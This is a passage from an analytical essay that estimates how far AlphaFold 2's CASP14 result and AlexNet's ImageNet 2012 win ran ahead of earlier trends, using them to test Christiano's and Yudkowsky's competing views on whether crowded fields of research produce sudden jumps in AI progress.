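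The most surprising test removed the structure module's three-dimensional attention, which many outsiders had expected to be central. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a protein researcher who had reviewed the paper for publication, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that accuracy hardly fell without this attention as long as recycling remained, but fell considerably when both were removed. He thought that removing only recycling also made little difference, though a reader commented that the published charts showed a clear loss without it. Either way, one part could partly make up for the lack of the other.

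A weaker AlphaFold 2 was possible, just as a weaker AlexNet was. A version without either database would have lost about six points and still have led the contest easily. DeepMind presumably built weaker versions first, but no earlier CASP round scored them.

### The CASP14 scores

CASP mostly scores domains, the parts of a protein that each fold into a compact unit. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2 over 92 domains. A group may submit five predictions for each target, and AlphaFold 2's best predictions scored above 90 on 58 domains and above 70 on 87 domains. DeepMind reported a median of 87.0 for the free modelling targets.

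With the worst-placed 5 percent of each domain excluded, AlphaFold 2's backbones had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.85 to 1.16 for AlphaFold 2 and 2.7 to 4.0 for the runner-up, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted only four targets on which another group had a higher GDT_TS.

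The assessors ranked the groups by z-scores, which show how far each group was from the average on a given target:

z = (the group's score − the average score of all groups) ÷ the standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. If the average on a target is 50 and the standard deviation is 16, a group that scores 90 has a z-score of 2.5. The assessors add up each group's z-scores over all the targets, limiting how much very poor predictions can lower the total. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group, David Baker's at the University of Washington, had 90.8. (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives a slightly different total for Baker's group, 92.1, from the contest's website.) Averaged over 92 domains, the totals are about 2.7 and 1.0 per domain.

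The first AlphaFold had a much smaller lead in 2018. Its total z-score on the two hardest classes of target was 68.3, against 48.2 for the runner-up, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. But z-scores can't measure years of progress, because they depend on who else enters. Many weak entries would raise the winner's z-score even if the winner's predictions stayed the same.

A few things might have inflated the 2020 result, but none by much. DeepMind's researchers intervened manually on some difficult targets, which added 1.14 points to the average. AlQuraishi had worried that the targets might be easy, but he reports that the organisers found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. AlphaFold 2 also did well on proteins outside the contest. Its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in its training data, a stricter test because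 it covers whole chains.

Some of AlphaFold 2's low scores probably reflect errors in the experiments. Its prediction for one free modelling target, T1029, scored very low, but when other researchers reanalysed the laboratory data, their new structure matched the prediction with a GDT_TS of 89.

### The trend before 2020

AlQuraishi, who competed in the 2018 contest, reviewed the earlier record afterwards in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He describes the best scores on free modelling targets as basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012, a period that includes CASP7 in 2006. The scores began to rise in 2014, rose substantially in 2016 and rose again in 2018.

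AlQuraishi compared the first AlphaFold's progress with the average improvement per contest between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one contest, while the runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, made almost exactly one. DeepMind's extra 0.8 of a contest's progress therefore came about 1.6 years early. AlQuraishi advised taking these figures with "a mountainful of salt", since they rest on only a few rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies.

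CASP also tests whether programs can predict which amino acids touch each other, and progress on this task followed a similar course. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that accuracy stayed at around 20 percent from 2000 to 2014, then reached almost 50 percent in 2016 and about 70 percent in 2018. The field had clearly sped up before AlphaFold 2, starting before DeepMind entered CASP.

To convert AlQuraishi's comparison into points, we can use the median free modelling scores usually quoted for 2018, 58.9 for the first AlphaFold and 52.5 for the next best group. If that 6.4-point gap is 0.8 of a contest's progress, then scores rose by about 8 points per contest, or 4 points a year. Working backwards from 52.5 at that rate, the best score would have been about 44.5 in 2016 and 28.5 in 2012. These are rough estimates, partly because AlQuraishi used averages and the quoted scores are medians.

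### How many years early

The first baseline is the trend before 2018. AlphaFold 2 raised the best free modelling median from 58.9 to 87.0, or 28.1 points, in two years. At 4 points a year that much progress would have taken seven years:

(87.0 − 58.9) ÷ 4 − 2 ≈ 5.0 years

Counting from 2016 instead would give 6.6 years, because it would include the 1.6 years by which the first AlphaFold was ahead of the trend. If we took the flat decade before 2012 as the trend, it would never have reached AlphaFold 2's result.

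The second baseline includes 2018. The best score rose by about 14.4 points between 2016 and 2018, or 7.2 points a year, and at that rate AlphaFold 2 was much less early:

28.1 ÷ 7.2 − 2 ≈ 1.9 years

DeepMind does not account for all of this faster rate. AlQuraishi notes that the advance between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as the one the first AlphaFold made, though it got little press coverage.

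The third baseline is what the other groups had achieved by 2020. News reports at the time put the next best free modelling predictions about 25 points below AlphaFold 2's, at roughly 62. The best score outside DeepMind had therefore risen from 52.5 to 62 in two years, or 4.75 points a year:

(87.0 − 62) ÷ 4.75 ≈ 5.3 years

If we start from the first AlphaFold's 58.9 instead, the best score without AlphaFold 2 rose by only 3.1 points in two years. At that rate, the same lead equals 16.1 years of progress. This calculation most closely matches the ImageNet comparison, which also started from the earlier winner, but it seems to understate the rivals' progress because they had to catch up with the first AlphaFold before they could improve on its score.

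The table adds a second scale, the logarithm of the distance from a perfect 100. On that scale, going from 60 to 80 is as large a gain as going from 80 to 90.

| Earlier results that set the trend | GDT_TS points | Logarithm of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores, 2012 to 2016 | 5.0 years | 16.2 years |
| Best scores, 2012 to 2018 | 3.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Best scores, 2016 to 2018 | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |
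| Best groups outside DeepMind, 2018 and 2020 | 5.3 years | 9.6 years |
| First AlphaFold in 2018, best rival in 2020 | 16.1 years | 27.4 years |

Whether AlphaFold 2 passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold depends on the baseline and the scale. Measured in points, it could not have passed against the 2012 to 2016 trend, because that would have required a score of about 107 out of 100. On the logarithmic scale, it passes against three of the five baselines. The logarithmic scale seems fairer near the top, where the remaining errors are in small details and some are errors in the experiments.

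The 2020 targets were harder than those of 2018, so AlphaFold 2 would presumably have scored higher on the 2018 proteins, and the first three rows may be too low. Its rivals would presumably have scored higher too. That means they were improving faster than assumed in the last two rows, which may be too high.

This estimate can be checked against a separate forecast by AlQuraishi. In 2018 he suggested that if the trend continued, with the first AlphaFold included, the average free modelling score might reach about 85 after two more contests. He doubted that the trend would continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached that level at the next contest, two years earlier than he projected, which is close to the 1.9 years calculated above.

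The forecast was only for roughly correct overall shapes, though. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi writes that he hadn't expected most targets to score above 90, with the fine details right, until the late 2020s. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 was most of a decade early. He hadn't published this second forecast beforehand, so it deserves less weight, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own mistake. He also judged that even the next best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be in 2022.

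AlQuraishi considered the jump much larger than AlexNet's, and compared it to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012. The figures only partly support this. On the logarithmic scale, AlphaFold 2 was 5.7 to 16.2 years ahead of the trend in winning scores, while AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead. But AlexNet's lead over its rivals on the same scale was 12.7 years, which is between the two figures for AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals, 9.6 and 27.4 years.

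CASP14 is a more serious problem for Christiano, who does not expect giant jumps to make up most of a crowded field's progress. On the estimates above, AlphaFold 2 supplied about 48 percent of the improvement in the best free modelling score between 2012 and 2020, or 68 percent on the logarithmic scale. AlexNet supplied 44 percent of the improvement from 2010 to 2014, or 31 percent on the logarithmic scale. Adding the first AlphaFold's gain would raise DeepMind's share to about 73 percent of the improvement in points, although the rest of the field also made more than half of that earlier gain at the same time.

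### Two years between rounds

The jump looked sudden partly because CASP is held only every two years. Even if the score had risen steadily from 58.9 to 87.0, at a little over one point a month, people outside DeepMind would have seen a single rise of 28 points.

Secrecy between CASP rounds can also widen the winner's lead. AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that CASP's two-year cycle set the field's pace, with groups keeping their discoveries secret until the results came out. Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict distances between amino acids, which carry more information than a list of which ones touch. Zhang's group had a better program for turning predictions into shapes. AlQuraishi thought the two methods together might have rivalled the first AlphaFold, but neither group could build on the other's work in time. If the groups had shared results every few months, the 2018 winner's lead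 would probably have been smaller. Researchers can also test their programs in CAMEO, which runs between CASP rounds, but AlQuraishi found its targets often too easy to test them well.

An early sign of AlphaFold 2's progress became public in 2020, when the CASP community worked together to predict the unknown structures of ten coronavirus proteins and DeepMind took part with an earlier version of the system. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that its models later proved by far the most accurate for the two proteins whose structures experimenters had since found. The community had many programs for judging a prediction without knowing the true structure, but only one of them ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Other groups therefore couldn't recognise the advance at the time or benefit from it.

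The system improved during the contest, though outsiders looking a year later would have seen only the final version. One target was an RNA polymerase, a chain of 2,180 amino acids, which the organisers also set as nine separate pieces. When DeepMind's researchers first predicted the pieces separately, the average score was 67.4. By the end of the contest season, after further training on longer stretches of protein, the automatic system predicted the whole chain, and the average for the same pieces rose to 86.5.

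Infrequent contests make every advance look more abrupt than it was, but the schedule can't explain the whole jump. The calculations above already account for the two years between rounds. Earlier rounds also had the same schedule and much the same secrecy, so the schedule doesn't explain why progress was so much greater than in earlier two-year periods, or why it came from one group.

### What the other groups did next

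By 2020, other groups had substantially surpassed the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers had roughly matched it, even though DeepMind had published the full details late and released no code.

Other groups took less time to catch up with AlphaFold 2. In the summer of 2021 Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, a network that, like AlphaFold 2, exchanges information between sequences, pairs and coordinates. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe its accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's, though Baker's group claimed only to approach it. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code that July. Another academic team later trained its own version, OpenFold, from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

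After reading the method paper, AlQuraishi thought academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to match AlphaFold 2 on their own. He had first guessed ten years, and a friend had guessed two. RoseTTAFold's quick catch-up seems to conflict with his estimate but doesn't refute it, because Baker's group had heard DeepMind outline its approach at the CASP14 conference. AlQuraishi criticised the talk for its lack of detail, but other groups learned from it that the problem was soluble and roughly how. As with AlexNet, copying a method after seeing it succeed was much easier than finding it.

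DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but all the most successful methods for single proteins were built around AlphaFold 2. The leading groups improved on the standard version mainly by giving it better alignments or by running it many times and choosing among the results. At CASP16 in 2024, most of the strongest entries relied on AlphaFold 2 or its successor, AlphaFold 3, and the best groups rarely got the fold of a single domain wrong.

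ImageNet's error rate kept falling quickly for years after AlexNet. In CASP, scores for single proteins were so close to the maximum after 2020 that they could hardly have kept rising at a faster rate. The next big improvement was in predicting complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. Progress in that category was small in 2020, but accuracy rose greatly in 2022, when the groups were using AlphaFold 2's methods.

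Complexes remained harder to predict than single proteins, especially antibodies bound to their targets. AlphaFold 2 itself did worse on proteins with few known relatives and on those whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. It usually predicted only one shape for proteins that switch between several. The transport protein mentioned earlier can open towards the inside or the outside of a cell, and DeepMind's researchers had to intervene manually to get predictions of both forms.

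Deep learning also did worse than older methods on RNA structures in 2022, the year CASP added them. AlphaFold 2 does not show how a protein folds. The intermediate shapes it produces are steps in a calculation and need not resemble the movements of a real protein chain.

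## Teams, approaches or money: three ways to count competitors

Six teams entered ImageNet's classification task in 2012, and 97 research groups took part in CASP14. CASP14 was crowded by that count, and ImageNet moderately so. But most teams in each contest used similar methods, and DeepMind could put far more people and computing into CASP than a university laboratory. How crowded the contests were therefore depends on whether we count teams, approaches or effort.

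We count each entrant whose results the organisers scored on the measure in a given round as one team. We count approaches by grouping the entrants' methods into families that share a central idea. Effort is the working time, money and computing used to improve results on the measure, whoever supplies them. Twenty two-person teams using the same method count as twenty teams and one approach, with forty people in total. A company laboratory of forty people has as many people but counts as one team.

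### Counting teams

Even the number of teams is ambiguous. Two of the six teams in ImageNet 2012 were collaborations between the same two institutions, Xerox's European research centre and INRIA in Grenoble, and one researcher, Florent Perronnin, was on both teams. One could reasonably count them as a single team, for a total of five.

In CASP, "group" can mean a laboratory or one of several entries from the same laboratory. The organisers counted 97 groups with 215 methods in CASP14. Yet *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, which covers only the proteins whose shapes experimenters had found by electron microscopy, reports models from 142 groups. That figure presumably counts some laboratories more than once.

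CASP's history also suggests that the number of groups is a poor guide to progress. Participation grew from 35 groups in the first round to 215 in the fifth (2002) and 253 in the seventh (2006), according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, a report on the seventh round. Yet the best free modelling scores were flat for about ten years before 2012. If a crowd normally finds the small improvements, more than 200 groups should have found some. Either few small improvements were available, or the groups' work overlapped so much that there were far fewer separate searches than groups.

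CASP entries also influence one another within a round. Automatic servers submit first, and *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that "human" groups have more time and can study the servers' predictions before submitting their own. If a group starts from a good server prediction and adjusts it, its score partly reflects another laboratory's program. DeepMind entered as a human group and could have done this, but Jumper and colleagues report that their automatic system made almost all of AlphaFold 2's predictions without manual intervention.

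### What a crowd of similar teams is worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how much similarity can matter. Suppose n teams have results that vary equally widely, and every pair of teams has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that one team's result tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If a single result has variance V, the average of n results has variance

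V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Independent teams have r = 0, so the variance of their average is V ÷ n. We can therefore ask how many independent teams would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

equivalent independent teams = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 teams with a correlation of 0.9, this is

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.9) = 100 ÷ 90.1 ≈ 1.1

By this formula, a hundred teams count as about 1.1 teams. Adding another thousand would barely change the result, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is also about 1.1 here.

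This is an illustration, not an estimate for either contest. The relevant correlation is between the teams' chances of finding an improvement, and a contest held once a year or every two years provides very little data on that. The correlation between teams' scores on individual proteins would be the wrong measure, because some proteins are hard for every program and even unrelated methods would have correlated scores.

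The formula also exaggerates the problem, because it concerns the average result and a record depends on the best one. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 independent teams will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Correlation multiplies that margin by the square root of 1 − r, which is 0.32 when r is 0.9. The expected margin then falls to 0.8 standard deviations, slightly less than for the best of three independent teams. The table compares the two calculations for 100 teams.

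| Correlation between teams | Equivalent independent teams, by average result | Equivalent independent teams, by best result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | nearly 3 |

Similar teams therefore count for less than their number suggests, but if their results are only moderately correlated, having many of them still helps considerably. To treat a hundred teams as one, a critic has to show that they would almost always succeed or fail together, and a shared method isn't enough to prove that by itself.

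### Counting approaches

Entrants to ImageNet in 2012 used two approaches, Fisher vectors built from hand-designed features and AlexNet's convolutional network. The 2010 winner and the University of Amsterdam's 2011 entry also started from hand-designed features, but condensed them in other ways. Together with Fisher vectors, these methods count as one approach if they are grouped by their use of hand-designed features, and as several if they are grouped by how they condense them.

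CASP14 is harder to classify. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that the first AlphaFold's two-stage method had become the standard one, whereas AlphaFold 2 did the whole job with one network. Counting only the leading groups, not all 215 methods, CASP14 had two approaches if that difference makes AlphaFold 2 a new one, but only one if the central idea is deep learning from related sequences. In the second case, AlphaFold 2 was a much better version of what its rivals were doing.

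Anyone can group the competitors to suit their argument after seeing the result. A defender of the few-competitors hypothesis can put the winner in a group of its own, and a critic can put every competitor in the same group.

Yudkowsky made a related point about machine translation in his November 2021 debate with Christiano. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers were working on it worldwide, but thought most of them were applying existing techniques to another language or making tiny changes that beat the record by 1.2 percent, enough for a publication. If so, the 300 would explore very few new approaches. Christiano reasonably asked how many full-time workers "not that many" meant, but a more exact count would not show how many of them were trying something new.

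However, counting approaches can be just as misleading as counting teams. ImageNet had fewer competing approaches in 2014 than in 2012, since almost every team used convolutional networks, yet the winner's lead was far narrower. Teams that share an approach still compete to improve it, so the number of teams working on each approach also matters.

### People, computing and money

AlexNet's team was among the smallest in the 2012 contest. The organisers list three contributors for AlexNet and three to seven for each of the other five teams, which had 21 different people in total. Team size was a poor guide to results in other years too. Twelve people contributed to the winning entry in 2010, and two people from Xerox beat its score in 2011. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, listed one contributor, Matthew Zeiler. These lists don't show how long anyone worked, and some contributors may have done little.

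AlexNet's hardware was modest too. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained each network in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which people mostly bought for video games. The winning entry averaged five networks, so one pair of cards could have trained them all in about a month, not counting earlier experiments. Rivals could easily have bought the same cards, and Amsterdam had already used a graphics card to train the classifier for its 2011 entry. The organisers' account of the contest gives no budgets and no totals for the other teams' computing, so we can't say exactly how AlexNet compared, but there is no sign that it won by outspending anyone.

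DeepMind's team was about ten times the size of AlexNet's. The paper by Jumper and colleagues has 33 authors, all but one at DeepMind. The team tested the individual parts of its software for errors and checked the accuracy of the whole system every day. During the contest, a single researcher could run the system and analyse its predictions, and team members took weekly turns.

AlQuraishi wrote that training used around 128 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for several weeks. He called this a lot by academic standards, though not surprising for this kind of problem. DeepMind's method paper gives a more exact figure of 128 TPU cores (two to a chip) for about eleven days. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that making predictions for each protein had taken between 5 and 40 graphics cards for hours to days, an amount that AlQuraishi found hard to explain.

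| | ImageNet 2012 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 6, two of them overlapping | 97 groups with 215 methods, across all categories |
| Approaches | 2 | 1 or 2 among the leading groups |
| People on the winning team | 3 | 33 authors |
| People on each rival team | 3 to 7 | no figures |
| Hardware for one training run of the winner | 2 graphics cards for 5 to 6 days | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days |
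| Rivals' training hardware | no totals | no totals |
| Budgets | no figures | no figures |

AlphaFold 2's hardware is best compared with what other CASP groups had in 2020, because the ImageNet contest took place eight years earlier. Direct figures are missing, but AlQuraishi's experience is some evidence that a lack of computing power held academics back. His group had spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three dimensions, and he writes that the networks' heavy computing requirements slowed progress. But DeepMind later found that removing AlphaFold 2's three-dimensional attention hardly reduced its accuracy, so this particular shortage may not have decided the contest.

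AlQuraishi gave most credit for DeepMind's success to the individual researchers, and after that to how DeepMind organised them. He did not think resources were the main reason, although he warned against underestimating them. The researchers were professionals who stayed in the same job for years, had few administrative duties and worked towards one result. AlphaFold 2's CASP14 abstract had 18 joint first authors. In a university laboratory, students and postdoctoral researchers come and go, and each needs work under their own name.

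His explanation suggests that the size of the largest coordinated project may matter more than a field's total effort. Even with only one full-time researcher each, the other 96 groups in CASP14 would have outnumbered DeepMind's authors about three to one, although some competed only in other categories. But they lacked a comparable number of people working on one system. AlphaFold 2 therefore looks like the product of concentrated investment, competing against systems from small laboratories.

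The investment can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepMind had already entered CASP in 2018, and the first AlphaFold was only about 1.6 years ahead of the earlier trend. If a rich company's arrival were enough to cause a large jump, we would expect the jump in 2018. The delay could mean that the project needed four years to succeed, or that AlphaFold 2 depended on ideas DeepMind did not have in 2018. A record of DeepMind's spending would help distinguish between these explanations, but its papers on AlphaFold 2 don't report costs.

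### Christiano's sliding scale

Christiano's version of the few-competitors hypothesis is about effort, and it has no fixed line between crowded and uncrowded fields. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about the Atari program EfficientZero, he said that the more effort has already gone into improving a measure, the less likely a jump becomes, though it never becomes impossible. He also considered how many people were working on the new project. Past effort lowers the chance of a jump by using up the easy improvements, but a large new project can raise it by finding improvements that smaller projects could not.

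The effort behind a jump can often be checked. Beth Barnes, another participant in the EfficientZero debate, heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the main technique before it was focusing on learning from less data, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while. A serious failed attempt would have surprised Christiano, but this was not one. DeepMind also published similar results just after the debate. The jump turned out to be smaller than Yudkowsky had first thought. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the best comparable version of MuZero would need about four times as much play to match EfficientZero, and Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about four times and two times. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold gain did not challenge Christiano's view.

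AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is closer to AlphaFold 2. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano attributed this to a large laboratory replacing individual programmers. He said that one programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program. He also thought that AlphaGo had been only a few years ahead of the trend.

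Christiano's explanation can be tested. If a sudden rise in effort caused the jump, playing strength should rise abruptly when plotted against the date, but much more smoothly when plotted against research spending. Neither man made this plot. Christiano expected the data to fit his view, but he admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened.

When Yudkowsky raised AlphaFold 2, Christiano did not give the same explanation. He replied that he had "no idea" what it was good for or how large the community working on the problem was, and guessed that its value was pretty small. He proposed comparing what a result is worth with what the research cost. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, although even ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case selected for its success. He had no figures for either the value or the cost, so his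 reply does not settle whether AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample. The comparison with AlphaGo is also imperfect, because CASP's leading groups were established laboratories, and DeepMind's advantage over them was probably smaller than its advantage over a lone programmer.

AlexNet doesn't fit the AlphaGo pattern of a large laboratory replacing small ones, because three people built it with two graphics cards. Christiano can say only that the whole field was small. His ranking of fields supports this. He put computer vision in 2014 below language modelling in 2021, and the ImageNet contest had six times as many teams in 2014 as in 2012, so AlexNet's field must rank lower still. This makes the jump less surprising on his view, but it does not explain why AlexNet beat rivals with similar resources by such a large margin.

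AlexNet is also some evidence against another of Christiano's claims, that large coalitions of people and money will systematically beat small ones. Yudkowsky objected that small software companies often beat big corporations between 1980 and 2000. ImageNet 2012 supports him only weakly, because none of the teams was very large.

### Can the threshold move?

Critics can object that defenders of any argument from effort can raise the threshold after each jump. If a jump occurs in a field that spends $1 million a year, defenders can say that this is too little to count as crowded, and if one occurs at $100 million, they can ask for $10 billion. Yudkowsky said that whenever he looked for a future event on which Christiano would have a strong opinion, he was told that the present world was too different from the conditions Christiano expected later.

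Yudkowsky also pointed out that if jumps in unprofitable fields are only weak evidence against Christiano's view, then smooth progress in unprofitable fields should be only weak evidence for it. Many of the smooth trends in AI came from such fields. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, but that is the claim in dispute. A fair test has to count smooth trends and jumps by the same rule.

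A sliding scale avoids part of the problem because it has no threshold to move. Every jump counts against Christiano's view to some degree, and counts more in fields with more past effort. This only works if somebody estimates the effort without looking at the result. Otherwise, a defender of the view could lower the estimate after a jump as easily as they could raise a threshold.

The better reply is to fix the numbers in advance, and Christiano was willing to do so. He offered to bet on almost any kind of AI progress. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, and he wanted figures for both "big" and "crowded". He also said he would have been really surprised if the Atari work had turned out to be crucial to making robots learn.

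He also roughly estimated that language modelling in 2021 was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of semiconductors. Two months earlier he had guessed that hardware research cost about $100 billion a year. If that is the right comparison, language modelling came to between $10 million and $100 million a year. He said that even one clear counterexample a few orders of magnitude below the level he expected for world-changing AI would seriously challenge his view.

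These commitments make his view about advanced AI easier to test, but they don't help much with the two contests. Computer vision in 2012 ranked below language modelling in 2021 on his scale, and he never placed protein structure prediction on it. A fair rule for a future contest would have to specify in advance how much the field must have spent on the measure, how far one team may outspend the next, and how many years of progress count as a jump. Applying such a rule to ImageNet or CASP14 would require the budgets of the winners and their rivals, which neither contest has published.

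## Were the winning approaches neglected?

A large jump in a crowded field would be easier to explain if the winner had used an approach that the crowd ignored. This explanation mostly fits AlexNet, since convolutional networks were 32 years old in 2012 and few vision researchers used them, even after these networks had begun to win other contests. It mostly fails for AlphaFold 2, because the leading rivals also used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) on related protein sequences and lacked only some of AlphaFold 2's parts.

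An approach can be neglected in three ways. In general neglect, few researchers use it for anything. In field neglect, researchers use it successfully elsewhere, but few teams in the field do. In neglect of scale, people use the approach, but nobody gives it as much data and computing power as it needs. Neglect of scale can only begin once the data and computers exist, so a method that needs a million labelled photographs is not neglected in this sense before anyone has that many.

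### Convolutional networks before 2012

Kunihiko Fukushima described an ancestor of these networks, the neocognitron, in 1980. He drew on studies of the cat's visual cortex by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found some cells that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one place, and others that respond to such an edge anywhere in a small area. Fukushima's network alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell, so it could still recognise a pattern that had moved.

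In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. AlexNet used the same basic design and training method 23 years later.

Researchers did not generally neglect convolutional networks in between. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite work on them from 2009 to 2011 by at least five other groups. Programmers had also begun to run them on graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* lists such versions from 2006, 2009 and 2010.

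Mainstream computer vision, by contrast, had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until ImageNet 2012, according to LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning quoted by Dotan and Milli. As the approach's best-known supporters, they have some reason to exaggerate its neglect, but the contest's entries support their account. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012.

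### Why vision researchers passed them over

Vision researchers had several reasons to avoid neural networks, some of them good. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall great excitement about backpropagation in the 1980s, then disappointment when networks with many layers proved very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that training one from random starting weights was too difficult. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left its writer with the impression that neural networks had become a "backwater". Many researchers had moved to methods with more elegant mathematics, such as support vector machines.

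A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Only one boundary does this, and a standard procedure reliably finds it. Training a neural network carries no such guarantee. Two runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, and a poor result may come from a bad design, too little training or bad luck.

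The data sets of the time also favoured older methods, because most had only tens of thousands of labelled images. PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, according to Dotan and Milli, while ImageNet had about 1.46 million in 1,000 categories. They point out that deep networks usually need large data sets and that other methods often do better on small ones. A researcher who fairly compared deep networks with hand-designed features on the data available before ImageNet could reasonably have chosen hand-designed features.

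Computers were also too slow. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, write that convolutional networks work best when they are big and deep, but that training such networks on ordinary processors takes weeks, months or even years. Training one of their networks, which read Chinese characters, took a few days with graphics cards and would have taken more than a year without them.

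Prejudice also played a part. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers thought people had to design such systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. This is the winners' account, but it is more credible because they partly excuse their opponents by conceding that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s.

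Scale was therefore neglected, but only for a short time. ImageNet's training photographs became available in 2010. In February 2011, the Lugano group's *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a fast and adaptable program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. Raschka considers earlier graphics-card programs less flexible because, for example, they could not update the weights after every image. AlexNet won about 20 months after the Lugano report. Dropout, another useful technique, became public only in 2012, in a paper by Hinton's own group.

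### Warnings from other contests

Convolutional networks had been winning image recognition contests for more than a year before AlexNet. One of these contests was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011, in which programs had to tell apart 43 kinds of road sign. The organisers collected more than 50,000 images and also tested human volunteers. *Man vs. computer*, their paper on the contest, reports that convolutional networks did particularly well.

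The winning entry in the final phase identified 99.46 percent of the signs correctly, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report in *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*. The volunteers made about twice as many errors, and the second-best program about three times as many. LeCun's laboratory had entered its own convolutional network in the first phase. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011) reports that this network came second, with an accuracy of 98.97 percent.

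The Lugano group publicized its victories. In March 2012 its director, Schmidhuber (2012), sent out an announcement listing them. He claimed both first and second place in the early phase of the traffic sign contest, which doesn't quite fit with LeCun's account. He added that the networks needed no unsupervised pre-training, an extra stage of learning from unlabelled data that other researchers had recommended for deep networks. In July the group presented its results at CVPR, the leading conference in computer vision.

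Schmidhuber's totals depend on what he counts. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2021), he says his group's convolutional network won four contests in a row from May 2011. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) gives eight victories for deep networks by 2012. However, three of the victories he had announced came in 2009 handwriting contests and used recurrent networks, a different design that reads its input step by step. Four is the better figure for judging what vision researchers could have learned about convolutional networks, and Dotan and Milli also use it.

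Deep networks were also making progress in speech recognition. Dotan and Milli quote Matthew Zeiler, the 2013 ImageNet winner, who remembered "very promising results in speech recognition shortly before" AlexNet. He thought those results had less public impact than ImageNet.

### Could an observer have foreseen AlexNet?

The Lugano group's February 2012 paper gives enough figures for a rough forecast. The table compares the group's networks with the best earlier results on three tasks, and adds AlexNet.

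| Task | Training images | Categories | Width of network's input | Best earlier error | Network's error | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters, scanned | 938,679 | 3,755 | 48 pixels | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Chinese characters, from pen movements | 939,564 | 3,755 | 48 pixels | 7.61% | 5.61% | 26% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 10 | 32 pixels | 18.50% | 11.21% | 39% |
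| ImageNet 2012 (AlexNet, top-5 error) | about 1.2 million | 1,000 | 224 pixels | 25.8% | 16.4% | 36% |

An observer who expected a convolutional network to cut ImageNet's error by the same 26 to 39 percent would have forecast a winning error between 15.6 and 19.0 percent, a range that includes AlexNet's 16.4 percent.

Some of this agreement is luck. The other tasks allow only one guess, and AlexNet's first-guess improvement was smaller than forecast. It cut the best published error on the 2010 photographs from 45.7 to 37.5 percent, a relative reduction of 18 percent. The agreement also depends on the choice of tasks. On several sets of handwritten Latin letters and digits, Cireşan and colleagues made between 32 and 72 percent fewer errors than the best published results. Using those results would have made the forecast far too optimistic.

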